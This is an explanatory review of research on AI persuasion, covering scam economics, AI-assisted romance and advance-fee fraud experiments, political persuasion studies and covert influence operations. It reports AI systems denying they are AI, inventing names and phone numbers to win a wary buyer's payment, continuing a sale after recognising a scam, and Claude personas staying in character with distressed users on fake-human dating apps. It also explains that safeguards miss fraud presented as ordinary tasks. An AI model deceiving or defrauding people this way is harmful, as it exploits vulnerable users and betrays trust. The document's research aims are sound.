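Most conversations with AI involve no sales goal or conspiracy theory, but a model can still influence someone who only wants information. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined this in 6,000 simulated conversations. Five models talked with simulated users, who replied in 15 styles, about 40 questions from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge. In half the conversations, the model had no instructions to persuade.

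Even then, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting something in a particular light) in 34.3%. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained at least one technique. The commenters relied on negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did.

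The figure for the models is less alarming than it looks. The categories are so broad that explaining how nicotine patches work counts as a logical appeal, and by that standard almost any useful answer is persuasive. The AI that labelled the replies was also unreliable at identifying the techniques in them, with a precision of only 58.3% when checked against two experts. Nobody measured whether the replies would change a person's mind. Giving someone reasons to weigh isn't manipulation, so the audit measures how often models try to influence people in some way, not how often they do so unfairly.

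When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became more common by 18.4 percentage points. Prompts for the user to reflect on the matter fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%, so the models apparently did less to help people think for themselves.

The audit also found less adaptation than the sales experiment might suggest. Models changed their techniques with the topic, and encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health compared with 19.6% overall. But the mix stayed much the same whether users argued, asked for facts or told stories about themselves. Poungpeth and colleagues counted only types of technique, so a model could have made the same kind of logical appeal to two users but given each quite different reasons.

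## Fraud when every victim gets a different conversation

The labour of answering replies has always limited mass scams, because most people who reply never pay. A model that can hold the conversations removes much of that limit and changes which people are worth a criminal's time.

### Why an implausible email can make money

In a familiar scam email, a supposed Nigerian official offers the reader a share of a fortune, then asks for a fee to release it. Most people find the story ridiculous, and Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this helps the scammer.

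Herley treats how a scammer chooses whom to pursue as a classification problem, like screening for a rare disease. A true positive is someone who eventually pays, while a false positive takes up the scammer's time and pays nothing. When potential victims are rare, even a good method of finding them mostly selects people who will never pay.

Suppose that 100 people in a million would pay, and that a scammer can spot 90 of them while wrongly picking 1% of everyone else. The scammer would waste about 10,000 conversations, or 111 for every victim found. If only 10 people in a million would pay, a scammer with the same accuracy would find 9 of them and waste about 1,111 conversations for each. Herley shows that the share of potential victims whom a scammer can profitably pursue drops dramatically as potential victims become rarer.

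An absurd opening message filters out people who would have become suspicious later. They delete it at once, so the scammer spends no effort on them, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. In Herley's words, such an email "repels all but the most gullible".

The evidence for Herley's argument is thin. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he looked at the titles of scam emails but had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money may copy the Nigerian story because it is cheap and once worked well. Most of them may fail, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. Herley's arithmetic of wasted labour would still hold, and his analysis shows that an implausible message can be profitable, but it doesn't show that scammers choose one for that reason.

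### Who becomes worth a conversation

A scammer who cares only about money should continue a conversation if:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the person will pay, V is the amount the scammer would take, and c is the cost of the rest of the conversation. Suppose a successful scam takes $2,000. If the conversation costs $20 in labour, the chance of success has to be above 20 ÷ 2,000, or 1%. If a model brings the cost down to $2, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

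To see who this brings within reach, imagine 11,100 people who would answer a believable opening message. They fall into three invented groups:

| Group | People | Chance that each pays | Average takings per person | Worth $20? | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100 | 5% | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Wary | 1,000 | 0.5% | $10 | No | Yes |
| Sceptical | 10,000 | 0.05% | $1 | No | No |

If each conversation costs $20, the scammer talks only to the 100 trusting people, and five of them pay. At $2, the 1,000 wary people are worth talking to as well, and five of them pay too. The number of victims doubles, while the number of people who have to deal with a scammer rises elevenfold.

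This assumes the scammer can tell the groups apart. If not, the scammer has to use the opening message to sort them. The next table shows the scammer's profit from talking to everyone who replies, when messages of different plausibility draw replies from one, two or all three groups.

| Cost of a conversation | Only the trusting reply | The trusting and the wary reply | Everybody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
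| $20 | $8,000 | −$2,000 | −$192,000 |
| $2 | $9,800 | $17,800 | $7,800 |
| $0.20 | $9,980 | $19,780 | $27,780 |

When each conversation costs $20, only the absurd message makes money, as Herley's argument predicts. At $2, a more believable message that also attracts wary people earns nearly twice as much. At 20 cents, turning anybody away loses money. If the argument is right, cheap conversation should make scams more believable as well as more common, and careful people, who were safe because they weren't worth the effort, will lose some of that protection.

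Cheaper conversations also make people with little money more worthwhile targets. If a conversation costs a scammer $20, someone who could lose only $200 is worth pursuing only if the chance of success is above 10%. At $2 a conversation, the chance only has to be above 1%.

The scammer can also revise p after every reply, much as the choir's chatbot revised its estimate of Tom. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models this process for a scammer trying to tell genuine victims from scambaiters, who feign interest to waste a scammer's time. The cues are unreliable, so the scammer often needs several messages to decide. Scambaiters do real damage when they keep a human worker busy for an afternoon, but tying up a model costs the scammer a few cents.

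### How romance-baiting is organised

Most of the work in romance-baiting is conversation. The scammer befriends or courts someone through weeks of messages, then steers them into a fraudulent investment, usually in cryptocurrency. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior roles, such as team leader or money launderer.

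Criminal groups run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they control many of the workers through violence and debt. The work has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop the unpromising ones. In the second, they build trust through daily messages. In the third, senior staff take over, show the victim fake profits and press them to invest more.

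In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. Much of what they wrote came from scripts. One survivor said, "We just had to copy and paste," but also described training in personality types and in giving a target "emotional value". Workers took the plot and persona from the script and adapted the messages to each target. The last stage requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's resistance, and insiders considered it too critical to automate.

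The compounds also apply a rule much like the one above. Workers find out early on about a target's job, family and investing experience, and the team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. This screening takes labour from the start because it depends on what people reveal in conversation, whereas the Nigerian email screens people by their reaction to an absurd story.

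All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, polish the tone of messages, and draft replies from the chat history. OpenAI (2025) found similar activity when it banned a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that were translating and writing short comments for a romance and investment scam.

None of the insiders reported a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

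### A week of messages from a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each.

The volunteers believed that both partners were people. One was a member of the university with six hours of training. The other was an AI system, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that imitated casual texting, kept summaries of earlier days and denied being an AI. Both followed a week-long plan that the researchers had based on scammers' playbooks, though they offered friendship rather than romance. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the request to invest.

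The 22 people who finished the experiment trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007 for overall trust scores). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). They also gave the AI higher ratings for reliability and trust in online communication, but those differences could be due to chance.

The AI also got more people to do what it asked. Of the 22 volunteers, 10 (46%) installed the app that the AI suggested, compared with 4 (18%) for the human partner. Simple 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

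The paper describes the difference in compliance as significant, but whether it is depends on how many people agreed to both requests. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and 0.18 if none of them did. The result for trust is therefore more reliable than the better-known one for compliance.

The two requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have controlled for this.

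It is also unclear why volunteers trusted the AI partner more. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called it a very good listener and said it made them feel "heard and understood". The human partners were taking part as one of their regular work duties and may have found it hard to show the same interest in a stranger's day for a whole week. An AI that is always available and enthusiastic could win people's trust without understanding any of them particularly well. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, people also warmed to a chatbot through repeated contact, whether or not it had personal information about them.

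Some volunteers became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it apologized for being forgetful and the volunteer accepted that. After learning that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one, but that is much easier than working out whether a friendly stranger is a person.

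Gressel and colleagues argue that their results may understate the danger, because their volunteers were probably better at spotting online deception than typical victims. However, the human partners were less practised than real scammers, so the AI's lead over professionals could be smaller. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, whereas many real targets never reply or soon stop. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, and real scams often last for months. Still, the experiment shows that two models from 2024 and early 2025 could pass as a person for a week and gain at least as much trust as a briefly trained human.

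### What an automated scam costs

By late 2026 the insiders' view that forced labour was cheaper looked out of date. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, had AI agents attempt romance scams in a synthetic online environment and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres. The results depended on the class of model:

| Class of model | Result |
|---|---|
| Frontier models | Their safeguards prevented the scam |
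| Very small models | They weren't capable enough to run it on their own |
| Medium-sized open models | They could be misused, and cut the cost by more than 90% |

EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes tests of 19 models. A run counted as complete if the agent sent an email that asked for a bank transfer and included payment details. Only 21 of the 190 runs (11.1%) got that far, all of them with open-source models. This low average includes models that refused or couldn't do the task, while a criminal would use only models that could.

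The cost estimate and the insiders' account don't necessarily conflict. The insiders compared forced labour with the price of commercial models in 2024 and 2025, while *Cheap Date?* based its estimated saving on open models more than a year later.

With a saving this large, an AI can succeed much less often than a human worker and still cost no more per victim. The conversation cost per victim is c ÷ p, the cost of one conversation divided by the success rate. A worker who costs $20 a conversation and succeeds 5% of the time costs $400 per victim, and so does a model that costs $2 and succeeds 0.5% of the time. But a scammer with a short list of promising targets might prefer the worker, because each failed conversation uses up a target. The runs in *Cheap Date?* stopped at the request for money, so they can't show how often real people would pay.

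*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten models as sellers who offer free garden furniture online and ask for a delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The sellers' instructions described the offer and the fee but didn't call the offer a scam. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters who ranged from credulous to guarded.

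Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. By the rule above, a scammer who took $35 from each victim would cover this cost if about one buyer in 2,300 paid. At that price, almost anyone would be worth trying, however sceptical. Accounts, listings and a way to move the money would cost extra, and Squire didn't test any of those.

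The most revealing results involve the guarded buyer, who refused to pay an unknown seller without some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again. The table shows how many times each of seven of the sellers received money.

| Seller | Paid by the three easier buyers (of 90) | Paid by the guarded buyer (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 80 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89 | 15 |
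| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM succeeded by inventing what the buyer needed to hear, including a name and phone number that weren't in their instructions. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a phone number in 16 conversations and received the money in all 16. The models produced these numbers in response to a particular person's doubt, though a template could have included a false number from the start. This is a very simple form of adaptive manipulation, and it required no profile of the buyer.

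The Claude and GPT models gave in to the same buyer, nearly always by agreeing to payment on delivery. Grok refused every conversation. Meta's Muse model stopped 59 times to warn the buyer, although it resumed selling in a few cases.

Recognising the fraud didn't reliably prevent it. In 472 conversations, the seller identified the situation as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of these the buyer still paid. Some sellers reasoned that they were only playing a role. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no van. Squire observes that the models judged their own honesty rather than the buyer's risk. This illustrates why some definitions of deception by AI leave out intent, since the buyer would have paid for nothing whatever the model "intended".

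The payment rates are weak evidence of how human buyers would behave. Squire told the buyers that they were in a simulation and gave them instructions about what would persuade them to pay. Some behaved in ways that no person would. When one Muse seller warned its buyer about scams, the buyer, also Muse, treated the warning as an attempt to tamper with its instructions, ignored it and paid. Because each model played both sides, a seller's success also depends on how easily the same model gives in as a buyer.

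Squire's results seem to contradict the finding in *Cheap Date?* that frontier models' safeguards held. The most likely explanation is that safeguards depend on how much of the fraud is visible to the model. The purpose is obvious when an agent has to court someone and then email them to ask for a bank transfer. But a request to sell some furniture and collect a delivery fee looks ordinary, and so does a request to befriend someone.

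### AI fraud outside the laboratory

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that relied on ordinary-looking instructions. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person.

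The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, and mixed them into the same feed. These people made the video calls and social media connections that Claude couldn't, which helped convince users that the AI personas were real too. Another model suggested some of the hired people's replies.

Like the workers in the compounds, the personas improvised their replies but followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages. No single exchange showed Claude that the users were paying or had been promised human company, and its instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user revealed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

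Unlike an investment scam, these apps made money from the conversation itself. Users had a limited allowance of messages and bought more with in-app coins. A scammer who wants $2,000 at the end has to judge whether each conversation is worth the expense. An operator who charges by the message can profit from anyone who pays more than the model's replies cost, and so has no reason to drop a lonely person with little money.

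Anthropic doesn't say how much users lost. It chose the case because it was notable, not because it was typical, and a company can see only the misuse that passes through its own models. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) described a romance-scam bot that another criminal offered as a service to scammers who wanted help writing dating messages.

In scam compounds, people and AI still seem to share the work. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and had four days to make each target fall in love. He used software built on American companies' AI models, and on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors patrolled with electric batons.

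Records that he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is about 1,700 a day, far more than he could have talked to properly, so most probably received little more than an opening message. The targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey. A scammer would once have needed to know their languages or work with someone who did.

The same economics apply to phishing, in which an attacker impersonates someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or access. Researching and writing to one person used to take so much work that attackers did it only for valuable targets. Squire cites several experiments in which models wrote convincing fraudulent emails, including a 2024 test of automated, personalised phishing on human subjects.

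In a more recent case, Anthropic found that a group it links to Russian espionage had automated most of its phishing, from gathering public information about targets to sending the emails and checking for successes. People stepped in mainly to adjust the system. The group's wider operations targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic gives no success rate for the emails, so the case is evidence that AI saves attackers labour, not that its messages fool more people. Most phishing needs only one message, so it relies more on tailoring to the target's profile than on adapting to replies.

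### What the loss figures can show

Official figures for fraud losses don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Americans lost at least $10 billion to scam operations based in Southeast Asia in 2024, 66% more than the year before, according to US Treasury figures reported by Frank on Fraud (2025). *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate of up to $195.9 billion for all US consumer fraud that year. That estimate allows for the many victims who never report their losses, so it depends heavily on assumptions about their number.

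Romance scams also grew in 2025. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that losses rose by 38% and that older Americans lost more than $500 million.

Australia's figures are a reason to be cautious about attributing these increases to AI. Reported losses there fell from $34.3 million in 2023 to $23.6 million in 2024, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026). They fell even though LLMs became the compounds' main tool for writing messages in 2024. Losses then rose again, and by September 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Enforcement, bank checks, the number of workers in the compounds and people's willingness to report could each raise or lower the figures.

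Better reporting by victims wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they often can't know who or what wrote to them. The volunteers in the week-long experiment could pick out the AI only after the researchers told them there was one. Measuring AI's contribution would take records from inside the operations of how many people each worker handled, and how many of those people paid, before and after the workers began using the models.

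## Propaganda and political influence outside the laboratory

Anyone who wants to swing an election has to persuade far more people than a scammer, who can profit if one person in a thousand pays. Broadcast propaganda gives every voter the same message. An LLM could argue with each voter separately, and LLMs do this very well in experiments. There is little evidence that this has changed much in real politics, and researchers disagree about whether the effects are small or just hard to detect.

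### What a private conversation gains and loses

Suppose the campaign for a new tram line puts up posters promising a stop outside the hospital. Opponents can read the posters, check the promise against the plans and publish a reply. A chatbot could promise the hospital stop to retired people and a stop at the business park to commuters, and neither group would know what the other had heard. Unlike a poster, it could also answer a voter who worries about the cost.

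People see a political poster on the way to work without choosing to, while a conversation with an AI system takes several minutes of their attention and ends when they lose interest. According to LSE's account of the 19-model study, the conditions that make AI most persuasive, long engagement with arguments full of information, may also be the hardest to achieve in the real world.

Public messages can also provide social proof, which is the influence of seeing that other people hold a view. A passer-by who sees tram posters in forty windows can tell that the neighbours want a tram. A voter in a private chat with the campaign's bot hears about the neighbours' views only if the bot mentions them, and then has to trust what it says.

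Broadcasters can also repeat a message for years. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that many studies have found that repetition powerfully affects audiences, and that recent long-term studies support the idea that media can influence attitudes and behaviour. It cites research by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof on tabloid newspapers and hostility to the European Union in England. They used a natural experiment on Merseyside, where many people stopped buying *The Sun* because of its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Hostility to the EU then fell there compared with similar areas. The wartime campaigns Lazarsfeld studied had rarely changed minds, but they did not run for decades.

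A chatbot that someone uses every day could repeat itself too. Most experiments can't test this, because they last for one conversation.

### Conversations with voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland each talk to an AI model that argued for one of the leading candidates before a national election. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). After about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

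The effects in Canada and Poland were much larger, at around 10 points among people who had opposed the candidate. American voters may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. If so, a model would influence voters more in smaller contests and when the candidates are less familiar.

Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, attributes the models' success to the amount of factual material they supplied, some of it false, rather than to tailoring. Models that argued for candidates on the right made more false claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know" and spread uneven inaccuracies, even when the models are told to be truthful.

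Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political adverts. But the comparison is indirect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* notes that Lin and colleagues took the figures for adverts from earlier experiments with different participants and settings.

Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they had agreed to talk to it. Neither is true of most voters during a real campaign.

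### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it tries to influence them without saying so. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

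Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a two-answer version of the policy question, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument.

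If the groups were equal in size and everyone completed the final survey, each had about 1,050 people. A simple 95% confidence interval for the covert effect would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. The covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is very unlikely to be more than about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

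An average this small has two quite different possible explanations. Write s for the share of people with whom the chatbot got a chance to argue, and d for its average effect on them. If it had no effect on anyone else, then:

average effect = s × d

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that the topic came up with everyone and each person moved by that amount, in which case covert argument hardly works. It could also mean that the topic came up with only one person in ten and those people moved by 0.34, almost as much as people did in the open conversation. In that case, covert argument works well in the few conversations where the topic comes up.

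The difference hardly matters for the policy in the experiment, because public opinion moves by the same small amount either way. It matters a great deal for topics that people raise more often. Few people regularly ask a chatbot about economic policy, but many ask about their health, money or relationships, often when they are about to make a decision. In the role-played choices that Sabour and colleagues studied, people asked an assistant for advice, and giving the assistant a hidden aim roughly doubled or tripled the share who shifted towards a harmful option. This is consistent with Kalla's result, because Sabour's participants had a reason to discuss the choice that the assistant was designed to influence.

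The chatbot in Kalla's experiment also argued against views that participants already held. A covert persuader might do better on a new issue, where people have no opinion yet, or by getting existing supporters to act. Most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments came from people who already agreed.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while the effect of an argument slipped into the second week had more than a month to fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that most of an AI's effect on opinions had disappeared five to ten months later. But a persuader outside the laboratory would face the same fading, which is a reason to expect small lasting effects from open persuasion too.

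The experiment provides some evidence about long-term relationships with AI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues predicted in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them and formed one-sided attachments. Eight weeks of ordinary use in the experiment didn't produce a large effect of this kind. A companion that someone confides in every night could have a larger effect, because the person trusts it more and politics might come up more often.

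A more capable model might argue more skilfully, but it would still have to wait for the topic to arise or raise it itself and risk people noticing or losing interest. A model's skill may therefore matter less than its control over what people talk about and see. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on more advanced systems, argues that such an AI could influence a person's allies and social media feed as well as the person. An eight-week trial of a single chatbot cannot test this broader influence.

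Even a small effect could matter if a chatbot had enough users. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A shift of one percentage point among those users would be about 1.2 million people. However, the shift would be in opinion on one policy, not in votes, and only someone who controlled the chatbots could attempt it.

### What a persuaded voter costs

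A campaign without its own popular chatbot has to pay to get people into a conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost and compared it with the cost of video adverts. In their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. One experiment measured opinions again five weeks later, and both methods still had an effect of roughly 5 percentage points. The cost of each persuaded voter is then:

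cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on that person

For the adverts, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand views on YouTube, or 5 cents a view. They also assumed that the real effect was only 1% of the measured one, or 0.05 percentage points, because people pay less attention to adverts at home than in an experiment. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100.

The researchers recruited people for the chatbot in two ways through adverts on Meta's platforms, and took a third estimate from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks.

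| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $3.68 in the second row was spent getting someone to start talking.

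The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's measured effect is assumed to persist in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would cut the cost of adverts from $100 to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues didn't reduce the chatbot's effect, although they noticed that people recruited through Prolific engaged more with it than people recruited through Meta. If the chatbot were half as effective in practice, its cost would double, to between $96 and $148. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper than adverts.

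Chen and colleagues also concluded that adverts are easier to scale. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 supporters. Recruiting everyone on Prolific in the United States, about 110,000 people, would gain only 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert that offered payment, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Showing the same advert to 130 million American adults might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters.

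The Meta figure is larger than the YouTube one, but it assumes an audience three times as big. Both methods gain about four or five supporters for every 10,000 people who see the advert. This similarity again depends on the 1% assumption. With the experts' median answer, the YouTube campaign would gain about 294,000 supporters. A campaign can also show adverts to the same people again next month, but it may soon run out of the few people willing to chat with a political bot.

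Newer models would make chatbots more cost-effective. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, a chatbot arguing against raising the minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advert. An effect twice as large as the older chatbot's would halve the cost per persuaded voter if it lasted as well, but it wouldn't make more people answer the invitation.

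### How voters judge campaigns that use AI

A campaign may also lose goodwill by using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that an organisation wanted to talk to them about a political issue they considered important. The descriptions varied in whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether its stated purpose was to inform people or to persuade them.

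In both countries, people saw contact from an AI as less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive purpose had similar effects. The researchers suggest that people may resist persuasion because it threatens their freedom to keep their opinion, but may object to an AI because a machine seems the wrong kind of participant in a political discussion, since nobody can hold it to account for what it says.

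The AI penalty didn't consistently apply to people's willingness to take part, which matters most for reaching them. Participants also judged a description rather than an actual conversation. In other experiments, people who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. A voter might dislike the idea of a campaign bot and still find its arguments convincing.

The penalty also gives campaigns a motive to hide their use of AI. Participants in this study always knew whether a person or a chatbot was contacting them, and new rules increasingly require such disclosure. A campaign that didn't disclose its use of AI would avoid the penalty as long as nobody found out.

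### The sceptics' case

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting someone's attention, and thinks changing an existing opinion is harder still. Simon therefore expects a series of bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it to swindle others or to help smokers quit.

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, none of which a doorstep canvasser can count on.

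In the 2026 U.S. midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes one candidate, Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots to text voters although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI." Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use these conversations to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds.

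But few voters reply. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that response rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. If the lasting effect were the 5 percentage points that Chen and colleagues assumed, the campaign would gain about 85 supporters. That could decide a very close local race, but pollsters would not detect it.

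Tadepalli's evidence from the national results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of this, lost heavily. If late persuasion by Republicans had worked, they should have beaten their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. However, these adverts show everyone the same thing and can't respond to viewers, so their failure is little evidence about how well adaptive conversation works. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. The results make a large AI effect in Republicans' favour unlikely, but can't rule out a small one.

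### What governments have done with AI

Covert operations by foreign governments are also worth examining because the people who run them have fewer scruples than most political campaigners. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's first report on such operations, which was published in 2024 and covered five of them. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

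Several later operations also seem to have been ordinary propaganda with AI as a writing tool. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign apparently reached relatively small audiences.

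A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it 5 on the scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

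This operation is a counterexample to the claim that such operations never work, but AI persuasion doesn't seem to have been the reason for its success. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to create fake leaked documents, but that much of the organisation's published material appeared to be original research by local employees. Those employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, so they could approach people in good faith. Some of the evidence of impact also comes from the operators' own claims that news outlets had picked up their stories, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

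An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. Editors who accept such articles give the operators a ready audience, but every reader of an article sees the same text.

These cases are therefore little evidence for or against adaptive persuasion. OpenAI, like Anthropic, can catch only people who use its models, so an operator running an open model on a private server would leave no record for either company to find.

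### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In the best-known case of AI arguing covertly with individual members of the public, a University of Zurich team ran AI accounts for several months on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments without revealing that an AI had written them. Some claimed false identities, such as a survivor of sexual assault or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

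The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. In April 2025 the moderators announced to users that an unauthorised experiment had taken place. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results formally, but an extended abstract had already circulated. The researchers' names have never been made public, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later study of the tactics the accounts used.

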